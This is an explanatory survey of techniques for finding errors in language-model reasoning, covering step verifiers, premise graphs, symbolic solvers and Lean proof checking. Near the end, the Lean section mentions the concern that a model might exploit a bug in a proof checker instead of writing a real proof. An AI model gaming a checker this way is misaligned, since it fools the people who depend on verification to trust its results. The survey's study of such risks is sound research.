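A model that checks its own solution might repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. This may partly reflect a bias towards its own work, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors were apparently subtler. Both verifiers caught the largest share of errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions.

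Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model wrote correctly with the share of its own steps it judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, and they conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than writing one. But this is a weak test of verification, because a model that approved all its own steps would score the same on both measures without detecting any errors.

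Longer reasoning raised balanced F1 on single steps. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6 and the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller model brought no meaningful improvement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to work through the steps in order and needs time for each one. The quick attempts may also tend to miss the same errors, in which case a vote can't recover them.

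### Whether checking a proof needs the strongest models

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models judge olympiad-level proofs as a whole, using proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fairly small gap given the difference in size. But the smaller models were less consistent. When the researchers repeated a question three times, the share of proofs that received the same verdict each time was up to 25 percentage points lower than for the strongest models.

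Most of the gap in accuracy came from flawed proofs that the smaller models accepted. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty argument and approved it. Other times it filled in a missing argument itself and then treated the proof as complete. Prompting the models to grade each step rigorously nearly eliminated these errors for most of them, but it also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by as much as 27 points.

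Naik and colleagues then had a coding agent search for better prompts. One of these prompts uses the verifier's tendency to fill gaps by having the model repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The final system runs a small model 12 times with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight runs approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, slightly above the larger models. The system probably helped because its runs check for different faults, unlike those in Pandit and colleagues' majority vote.

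A small model can therefore be a good verifier, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The small model had 12 attempts with carefully selected prompts, while each larger model had one attempt at a time with an ordinary prompt. The prompt search also used proofs from one of the three test sets. The proofs required such judgements because they were written in ordinary language rather than in a form a machine can check.

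### Science, logic and newer models

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the ProcessBench task to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, including analogy and inference to the best explanation. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution and discussed their disagreements in up to two rounds. The table gives average balanced F1 on this set and on ProcessBench.

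| Detector | ProcessBench | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.5, no extended reasoning | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |

Every detector did worse outside mathematics, and the mathematical scorer's score fell by more than half. VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, scored nearly as high as the mathematical scorer with about a ninth of the parameters. The new traces average 13.7 steps, about twice as many as those in ProcessBench, so some of the drop may come from having more steps to choose from.

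Process reward models and critics failed in different ways. In solutions that contained an error, the four best process reward models missed the first faulty step 53% of the time on average, and 23% of the time they flagged an earlier step that annotators had marked correct. They did worst on errors of knowledge, such as false claims about biology, missing 67% of them. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning missed only 18% of first errors but flagged an earlier step in 42% of the solutions. Some of those early flags may be real faults that the annotators overlooked, but a user would still have to check them all.

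These newer models scored lower on ProcessBench than the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues reported for o1-mini in 2024, but they are probably not worse at mathematics. The two studies used different prompts and settings, and a critic stricter than the annotators loses points whenever it flags a step they accepted. ProcessBench scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

### The right step for the wrong reason

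All these benchmarks compare the position of the flagged step with the annotators' label and do not score the critic's explanation. A critic could reject step 4 of the migraine trace on the grounds that two days a month is too small a benefit to matter, and it would get the same full credit as a critic that pointed out the missing trial B. But a model that revised its answer in response to the first critic would still leave out the larger trial.

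Naik and colleagues roughly estimated how often this happens. They gave two small models flawed proofs with the prompts designed to find errors, then compared the faults the models reported with reference descriptions of the errors. About 15% of the reported faults did not match. GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions using correct proofs and grading guides, and the researchers checked only 15 of the 140. A proof can also contain more than one error, so some mismatches may have been valid criticisms. The true rate could be lower for these models, and it may be quite different for critics that have to point to a single step.

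## Tracing an error to the step where it began

An argument has the structure of a graph, though critics and step scorers usually treat it as a list. Each step depends on a few earlier statements, which may be far back, and not on the rest. In the migraine trace, step 3 (the invented review) comes after step 2 but doesn't depend on it, so an error in step 2 leaves step 3 unaffected. Step 5 depends on step 4, so the error in step 4 carries over to it.

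In a premise graph, each step is linked to its premises, so a detector can check a step against those premises alone. It can also start from a wrong conclusion and follow the links back to the steps that could have caused it.

This matters most for long traces. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 traces from five models as graphs whose nodes are sentences or parts of sentences. Traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics averaged 456 nodes, but for every model and task, the average node had only 1.3 to 2.0 links from earlier nodes.

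### Judging a step by its premises alone

Mukherjee and colleagues call their method Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains, or PARC. It has three stages:

1. A language model reads the solution so far and lists the premises of each new step.
2. The model checks the step for mathematical mistakes by reading it in isolation, then checks whether it is consistent with its premises.
3. An ordinary program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program labels it an inherited error.

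To test PARC, the researchers sampled correct and incorrect solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to problems from four mathematical datasets, including the school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and carry the consequences through the later steps. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five.

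Seven models then judged the steps twice, once given the whole solution so far and once given only the premises they had extracted. With only the premises, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. Mukherjee and colleagues report gains of 6 to 16 percentage points, but some results fall outside that range, including Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH, which fell by 5 points.

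The table shows accuracy by type of step in incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems.

| Model | In view | Correct steps | Steps with a new error | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

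The gain was largest for inherited errors, but the scoring probably exaggerates it. A model that labeled an inherited error as an ordinary one got no credit, even though it had detected an error.

PARC also produces more false alarms. On correct solutions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.4% for GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8% for MATH problems. The third stage can multiply false alarms, because when a correct step is flagged, every step that depends on it looks like an inherited error. Similarly, if the second stage misses an error, the steps built on that error will pass.

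Missing premises could also lower accuracy. If a model finds 90% of premises and its misses are independent, it finds all three premises of a step only 73% of the time (0.9³). In practice this mattered little for the three large models that the researchers tested with the reference premises. Their accuracy differed by less than 4 points from when they used the premises they had extracted themselves.

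Inserted errors were easier to find than natural ones. Given the whole solution so far, GPT-4o scored 75.3% on GSM8K solutions with inserted errors and 53.8% on solutions that were wrong to begin with. Tests that use only inserted errors may therefore make a detector look better than it is.

### ARES

PARC treats each premise as either right or wrong. You and colleagues developed a method that gives each step a probability and takes it into account when judging later steps. They call it Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability, or ARES. (An unrelated program for evaluating retrieval-based question answering has the same name.)

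ARES starts from "base claims", such as the facts in the question, each with a given probability of being sound. In each run, the program randomly includes each base claim with that probability. A language model then estimates the probability that the included claims entail step 1, and the program randomly keeps step 1 as a premise with that probability. The model judges step 2 from the base claims and steps kept so far, and the run continues this way to the last step. After many runs, a step's score is the average of the model's estimates for it.

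The exact score of step k, which the runs approximate, is:

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(C(α), step k)

Here α is one possible selection of earlier statements, Pr(α) is the probability that a run makes that selection, C(α) is the set of selected statements, and E is the judge's probability that those statements entail step k. The sum covers every selection. With 20 earlier statements there are over a million selections, so ARES estimates the sum from a sample of them.

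For example, a model has to take 15% of 80, add 6 and halve the result. The correct answer is 9. The model writes three steps, and the base claims are certain. The judge gives step 1 a probability of 0.10. It gives each later step 0.95 if the previous step is among the premises and 0.05 if not.

| Step | Calculation | ARES score | Score with all earlier steps in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 15% of 80 is 14. | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
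| 2. Adding 6 gives 20. | 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 3. Half of that is 10, the answer. | 0.14 × 0.95 + 0.86 × 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, ARES flags all three steps, while a judge that treats the earlier steps as correct flags only the first. But the ARES score gradually rises because the judge is slightly unreliable. If the chain continued with the same probabilities, the score would rise towards 0.5, and the scores of a correct chain would fall towards it, so the method needs a very accurate judge on long chains.

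### What the guarantee covers

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a chain of m steps, the number of runs N must satisfy:

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With at least this many runs, the probability that every estimated score is within ε of the exact score is at least 1 − δ. For the three-step chain with ε and δ both 0.1, N is ln(60) ÷ 0.02, or 205 runs. A ten-step chain needs 265. Raising ε to 0.4 reduces the number for ten steps to 17. This change barely affected the results on two of the four test sets but lowered the score on one of the others from 64.0% to 59.5%.

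The guarantee covers only sampling error, because the exact score depends on the judge's own probabilities. If the judge wrongly gave "15% of 80 is 14" a probability of 0.95, more runs would only make the estimate of the wrong score more precise. The guarantee also takes the probabilities of the base claims as given. A solver could replace the language model as judge, but someone would first have to translate the steps into formal logic.

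The judge's probabilities are also rough. It chooses one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the program converts them to numbers from 0 to 1, so "very likely" counts as certain.

### Where ARES helped

The researchers report an average macro-F1 of 72.1% across four test sets, 8.2 points higher than the alternatives. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faulty and sound steps. GPT-4o mini is the judge in the results below.

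| Test set | ARES | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (solutions with inserted errors) | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| DeltaBench (long traces) | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 90.3% | 62.8% |
| CaptainCookRecipes (recipes) | 63.3% | 58.9% |

Almost all the gain comes from the last two sets, which You and colleagues built to contain inherited errors. ClaimTrees consists of chains of made-up rules with one rule missing, so every step from the gap onwards is unsound. In one example, step 7 uses a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, and step 8 correctly applies a real rule to get from SG to C6. A judge shown all the earlier steps scored step 8 at 1.00, while ARES scored it at 0.00. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES scored at least 89%, while the other methods fell to 30–40%.

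On the other two sets, ARES did about as well as simpler methods. The ARES paper explains that errors propagate less in naturally occurring data and that annotators don't always label inherited errors.

The results also depended on the judge. When the judge was Qwen3-4B, a small model that accepted too many steps, the ARES average fell to about 59%, and a simpler method beat ARES on every set except ClaimTrees.

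### Where an error begins and where it shows

PARC and ARES judge a step only by what comes before it, but an error can look acceptable until a later step exposes it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning trace about a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause, and steps 3 and 4 describe plausible genetic and immune factors. Only step 5 is obviously wrong, because it mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" (furosemide is a diuretic, and beta cells produce insulin). A detector that checked the steps in order located the error at step 5 instead of step 2.

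The researchers' own method, PRO, correctly chose step 2. It first checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, then whether it is a valid basis for the next. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits the two steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. The error becomes visible at the earliest step that still fails. To find where the error began, a language model proposes up to five candidate steps and rewrites each one. PRO checks whether each rewritten step fits the steps around it, then uses the results to choose among the candidates.

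Wang and colleagues tested PRO with four models on 400 solutions to school mathematics problems and 450 medical traces, half of which contained an inserted error. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four models. Graph of Verification (GoV) checks blocks of reasoning in order.

| Method | First errors found, mathematics | First errors found, medicine | Correct medical traces accepted |
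|---|---|---|---|
| PARC | 58–78% | 18–36% | 68–89% |
| GoV | 68–80% | 12–34% | 59–88% |
| PRO | 68–81% | 27–42% | 49–87% |

PRO was only slightly better than GoV in mathematics. In medicine, it found more errors but also rejected more correct traces, over half of them when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge. It still missed most first errors in the medical traces, and natural errors may be even harder to find.

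PRO's advantage over GoV grew with the length of the reasoning. In an arithmetic task with adjustable depth, PRO scored 98% and GoV 99% on the shortest problems, but PRO scored 57% and GoV 47% on the longest. This fits the idea that errors in longer chains can affect more steps before they become apparent.

With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO found 68% of first errors in the mathematics solutions, but only 45% without its last stage, which compares candidate origins. A simpler version that only checked the steps in order found 56%. Wang and colleagues also prove that checking in both directions never flags a trace later than checking forwards alone. This holds because the second check can only add flags, but the proof doesn't show that the flagged step is the origin.

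The same problem arises when several agents work together. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a program that starts from the final failure and works backwards through the outputs that agents reused. The earliest output on this path may not be the error that decided the outcome. The program searches separately for loops in which agents keep pursuing the same unsolved goal, because these loops may not follow any chain of premises.

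### Errors that the trace corrects

Benchmarks of first-error detection treat a solution as wrong from its first error onwards, whatever follows, a rule that Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. This suits a finished proof, but reasoning models often correct themselves. A trace might read "15% of 80 is 14. No, it's 12. Adding 6 gives 18." A first-error detector would flag the first sentence, although the answer doesn't depend on it. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted material and judging the derivation that remains.

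*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how existing step scorers handle self-correction, using two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected.

| Scorer | Accepted, no errors | Accepted, corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

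They then trained a scorer with two extra labelling rules. A step that builds on an error counts as wrong, but a step that corrects the error or makes a sound fresh start counts as right. Their scorer had an F1 of 83% on individual steps, compared with 77% for the best existing one. Part of this gain may come from the reference labels, which followed the same rules.

Other researchers use different rules to decide which steps are wrong. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, a step that only restates an earlier error can count as correct. It counts as wrong if it uses the error to advance the argument, for example to rule out an answer. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a language model marks a step as wrong if a later step corrects a flaw in it.

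A graph of reasoning steps can represent corrections directly. Lee and colleagues use links to show where a step is inferred from, verifies, contradicts or abandons an earlier one. They found that most of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' output did not contribute to the final answer. A detector could therefore follow the links back from the answer and report only the errors it finds along the way.

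This could still miss a decisive mistake. If the migraine trace had mentioned trial B but dismissed it because of an invented flaw, that flaw might not be a premise of the conclusion, even though it removed the main objection. The links are also uncertain, since the program that drew them had an F1 of 0.65 when compared with human annotations.

### Reflection that reinforces a mistake

A model that rechecks its answer doesn't always correct an error. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of their reflections kept an answer that was already right or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

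Lee and colleagues report more favourable results for self-correction because they also counted checks made before the first answer. Models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and the whole solution about 6 times. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right. Self-correction seems to work better during a derivation than after it.

Reflection may strengthen an early mistake. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols. Traces with hallucinated answers contained an average of 9.3 explicit reflections, and those with correct answers contained 4.4. Harder questions could cause both more reflection and more errors, so the counts alone are weak evidence. But in individual traces, the researchers saw the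 model return to a false claim and become more confident in it without new support.

They also added false statements to some questions. Even in traces that ended in a hallucination, the model corrected or rejected about three quarters of these statements. Sometimes it identified a statement as false but still invented further "facts" that agreed with the question.

Correcting an error where it began often failed to fix the answer. When Lu, Liu and colleagues edited flawed reasoning traces and let the model continue, its continuation followed 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucination. Edits near the start had more effect than later ones. Anyone who corrects a trace this way therefore also needs to check the new continuation.

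### Steps 4 and 5 of the migraine trace

In the premise graph of the migraine trace, step 5 points to step 4, the claim that the drug removes two migraine days a month. The figure in step 4 comes from step 1, and steps 2 and 3 also support the claim. PARC would accept the arithmetic in step 5 and label the step an inherited error if it had found a fault in step 4 or its premises.

With a strict judge, the error would begin at step 4. A lenient judge would pass step 4, and PARC would trace the error to the overstatement in step 2 and the invented review in step 3. If someone then corrected step 2 and deleted step 3, steps 4 and 5 would both pass based on step 1, which is true, even though the conclusion would still leave out trial B.

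Extracting premises makes this fault harder to detect. Step 4 doesn't rely on trial B, so a list of the step's premises would leave out the trial, and the judge would not receive it.

ARES can avoid this if the user supplies all three trial reports as base claims. You et al. included each base claim with a probability of 0.95. Suppose the judge gives step 4 a probability of 0.1 when trial B's report is included and 0.7 when it isn't. The score for step 4 is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13. If step 5 follows only from step 4, it also scores 0.13. But if the user supplies only the reports of trials A and C, both steps score 0.7 and pass.

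## Translating reasoning into formal logic

Critics and premise graphs both use a language model to judge whether a step follows from its premises. If the premises and the step are written as formulas instead of sentences, an ordinary program called a solver can often check this exactly. Several detectors therefore use a language model only to translate each step into logic, then run a solver on the result.

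### What a solver does

A solver takes a set of formulas and looks for a situation in which all of them are true. To test whether premises entail a conclusion, a detector gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no situation makes all of these true, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, so the premises entail it.

In a simplified version of trial C from the migraine example, every patient with aura improved, and Ann was one of the patients. To test whether Ann must have improved, the detector adds "Ann did not improve" to the premises. The solver finds a counterexample, a situation that fits all these statements because Ann doesn't have aura, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If the premises also state that Ann has aura, no counterexample exists and the conclusion follows.

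The detector can also give the solver the premises and the conclusion itself. If they cannot all be true together, the premises contradict the conclusion. Often the premises neither prove nor contradict the conclusion, as in the first version of Ann's case, where she may or may not have improved.

A solver uses the rules of logic and algebra to rule out large groups of situations at once, so it doesn't have to try each one. Z3, the solver used by some of the detectors below, also has built-in arithmetic, so no one has to supply a premise that 2023 minus 2005 is 18.

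No method can decide all formulas that contain "every" and "some", so a solver may give up or keep running, which leaves open whether the reasoning step is valid. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes a programming language that relies on a solver and notes that it is easy to write something that keeps the solver running for hours.

### VeriCoT and the example of Charlie

VeriCoT, which Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) presented in *VERICOT*, applies these tests to a chain of thought one step at a time:

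1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it still fails after several attempts, the program reports the step as "untranslatable".
2. The solver tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict the formula. If they do, the program reports a "contradiction".
3. If they don't, the solver tests whether they entail the formula. If they do, the step passes.
4. If they do neither, a language model proposes supporting premises from the question, the supplied documents or common sense. The program translates these premises and discards any that conflict with the accepted statements. If the rest make the step follow, it passes. Otherwise the program reports it as "ungrounded".

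A chain of reasoning passes only if every step in it passes. Discarding conflicting premises is essential because in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a single contradiction among the accepted statements would make every later step pass.

In the researchers' main example, a document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The formulas below use ∧ for "and", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is".

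| Step | Formula | Supporting premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same statement, from the question |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| 3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x) | The same rule with age(x, 2023) < 21, from the document |
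| 4. Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(charlie) | None needed |

Step 2 follows from step 1 only with the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, here 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 is narrower than the rule in the document, but it follows from that rule because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. Step 4 follows from the first three steps.

Suppose that step 2 gave Charlie's age as at most 15. The common-sense premise sets only an upper limit of 18, so it neither contradicts nor entails this step. Charlie could be 10, which fits both, or 17, which fits only the premise. The correct report is therefore "ungrounded", although Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction.

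A contradiction also requires a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one. Charlie would then have to be 17 or 18. People take the lower limit for granted, but a solver uses only the premises it is given. With the upper limit alone, it would find no contradiction in Charlie being minus five years old.

### What a pass and a failure indicate

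Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also translated them into formal logic. The questions came from ProofWriter (small sets of artificial facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about tax law). The column for failing chains is calculated from the other figures.

| Test set | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passing chains | Correct answers, failing chains | Correct answers, all chains |
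|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. It is weaker evidence on the other two datasets, and on BioASQ, passing chains were correct only about four percentage points more often than failing ones.

On all three datasets, a failure is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Flagging every failing chain on ProofWriter would catch 89% of the wrong answers, but only 39% of the flagged answers would be wrong. On BioASQ, about 20% of the flagged answers would be wrong, barely more than the 19% of all answers that were wrong.

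Some of the failing chains with correct answers probably did contain a bad step, but the comparison with answers can't show how many.

Many failures occur because a solver needs every premise to confirm entailment, and even careful writers leave out premises that every reader would supply. When the researchers switched off the search for supporting premises, only 3.3% of chains passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. With the search switched on, "ungrounded" was still the most common reason for failure.

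Feng and colleagues also gave the model the error reports and asked it to revise its failing chains. Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of correct answers changed by no more than about two points. The revised chains may have been better argued, or merely easier to translate and support.

*When the Chain Breaks* tested its combined fact check and logic check on much longer traces. In the logic check, a language model translates each step and its premises into a short program that runs Z3. The test used 13 DeltaBench traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, which annotators had labelled individually. The precision, recall and F1 below seem to be averages over the traces, so F1 is not the harmonic mean of the other two.

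| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact check and solver | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The program with the solver found more errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Any unstated assumption can make a step fail, and the program also flags a factual claim if a web search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence. The false alarms were partly by design, as the researchers argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm because the user has to search the whole trace to find it. The scores combine the solver's checks and the web search, so they don't show how much the solver contributed.

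An interface uses the flags to display each suspect step with its premises. In one session, a mathematics student used it to trace a wrong answer through a 97-step calculation. The written plan was to borrow one from the thousands digit, but the calculation never reduced that digit.

### Faulty formulas and convenient premises

A solver checks only the formulas, so its result is reliable only if the translation is accurate. Suppose the report of trial C is translated as "every patient in the trial improved", without the condition about aura. The solver will then confirm that Ann improved and accept step 2 of the migraine trace, which omits the same condition.

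A faulty translation can also make a sound step fail. If one formula calls a property HasAura and another calls it AuraPatient, the solver treats the two names as unrelated properties, and a conclusion that needs both formulas no longer follows. VeriCoT reduces this risk by giving the translating model the names already in use and adding new ones only when those are not enough.

Supporting premises can also hide errors. Step 4 of the migraine trace, that the drug removes two migraine days a month, doesn't follow from the result of trial A. But a model generating a supporting premise could propose that a drug causes the whole drop in migraine days among the patients who take it in a trial. This premise doesn't contradict steps 1 to 3. Once the program accepts it, step 4 follows and the solver passes a bad argument.

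VeriCoT can use another language model to judge the premises. In tests, the judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the question or documents as supported by their source, depending on the test set. It rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. At the 84% rate, an argument that needs three common-sense premises would have all three acceptable about 59% of the time (0.84³), assuming independence. The judge's ratings may also be wrong.

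Finding the error in an argument like step 4 therefore depends on a language model. The method still helps, because it states the doubtful premise explicitly. A doctor who might miss the error in step 4 would probably object to a written rule that every improvement during a trial is due to the drug.

### Separating translation errors from reasoning errors

When a step fails, the error may be in the reasoning or in the formula. To try to determine which, *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step twice into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. One translation follows the original wording. For the other, a language model first restates the step more strictly, making its scope and hidden assumptions explicit.

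A component called the Self-Auditor then compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two programs. It treats large differences as a sign that the translation may be wrong. It also makes small changes that the original text allows, such as renaming a variable or relaxing a constraint. If a change removes the failure, the Self-Auditor classifies the failure as a translation error. For example, if the two translations of a step use different names for aura and only one fails, changing the name would fix it, so SymDiag should not report a reasoning error.

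Steps that pass the Self-Auditor go through tests for consistency and entailment. When a step fails, SymDiag reports evidence that a person can check, such as a counterexample, a set of conflicting statements or a missing premise.

Cui and colleagues tested whether SymDiag could distinguish sound traces from defective ones, using 240 human-audited traces in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. SymDiag had an F1 of 70.7%, higher than four alternatives, including a vote among several model judges. Removing the solver's checks on individual steps reduced performance the most, and removing the Self-Auditor also reduced it substantially.

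The Self-Auditor's feedback also reduced translation errors from 20.1% to nearly zero in three rounds. But these are only syntax errors, meaning malformed Prolog code. A formula that drops the condition about aura can be well formed, so it would not be counted.

Comparing two translations can expose such an omission if only one of them contains it. But the same language model, gpt-oss-120B, produces both, and it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. The rule for combining them is also lenient, because a trace passes if all its steps pass in either approved translation. A single overly permissive translation could therefore let a faulty trace pass.

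SymDiag's reports suggest that typical errors change as models get larger. The two smallest models in the study often made arithmetic errors and left out necessary premises. The largest, gpt-oss-20B, made few arithmetic errors but more often applied rules that don't exist or confused one type of thing with another. A calculator would catch many of the small models' mistakes, but an invented rule is harder to detect because it can look like a legitimate premise.

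### Reasoning in a formal notation from the start

Another way to avoid translation errors is to have the model reason in a notation that a program can read. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model solves logic puzzles by making one small claim per turn, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities. If Alice, Bob and Carol own a cat, a dog and a fish, the program removes the cat from Bob's and Carol's options when it accepts this claim. A later claim that Bob doesn't own the dog leaves him only the fish, so the program assigns him the fish and Carol the dog.

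The program rejects a claim that conflicts with the grid and reports the conflict to the model. But it checks only whether a claim is consistent with earlier claims, not whether the claim is entailed or agrees with the clues. If a clue rules out a dog for Alice and the model's first claim is that Alice owns the dog, the program will accept that claim.

Claude Haiku solved 86% of 14 handmade puzzles with this check, and all of them when the program also identified the unsolved item with the fewest remaining options. It solved none with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. That 0% may be partly because the researchers' software misread Haiku's answers, as they acknowledge it did with those of another model, Claude Sonnet.

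Further tests on six of the puzzles suggest that the hints mattered more than error detection. The model solved 100% with hints alone and 72% with checking alone. When it failed with checking alone, it usually got stuck rather than contradicting itself. SymStep is therefore better evidence that a program can guide a model's search than that a program can detect bad reasoning.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a very simple logical language. Its checker tolerates minor slips in notation and identifies the first substantive error. Like SymDiag's Self-Auditor, this tolerance matters because a misplaced symbol is not a failure of reasoning. The strongest models often planned a proof well but made mistakes in carrying it out.

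The models also often wrote steps that they rejected when asked about the same inference on its own. Checking each step separately can therefore catch errors that a model missed while writing the proof, even when the same model does the checking.

### Complete proofs in Lean

Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. They write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, often using Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof, which provides a guarantee that critics reading informal proofs can't. The proof must supply everything the kernel needs, whereas VeriCoT has to infer an argument's missing premises.

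On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code.

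The code is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to review by hand, but the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed a day later that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file. Several independent checkers then accepted that file, which contained only the proof, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checking.

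Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that researchers found a number of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had seen no model do this without being asked. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's con-leche, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

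### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean shows that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check whether that statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because experts had already written and reviewed the statement in Mathlib. The Lean community put it in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

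A small oversight can change a statement completely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such proofs, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

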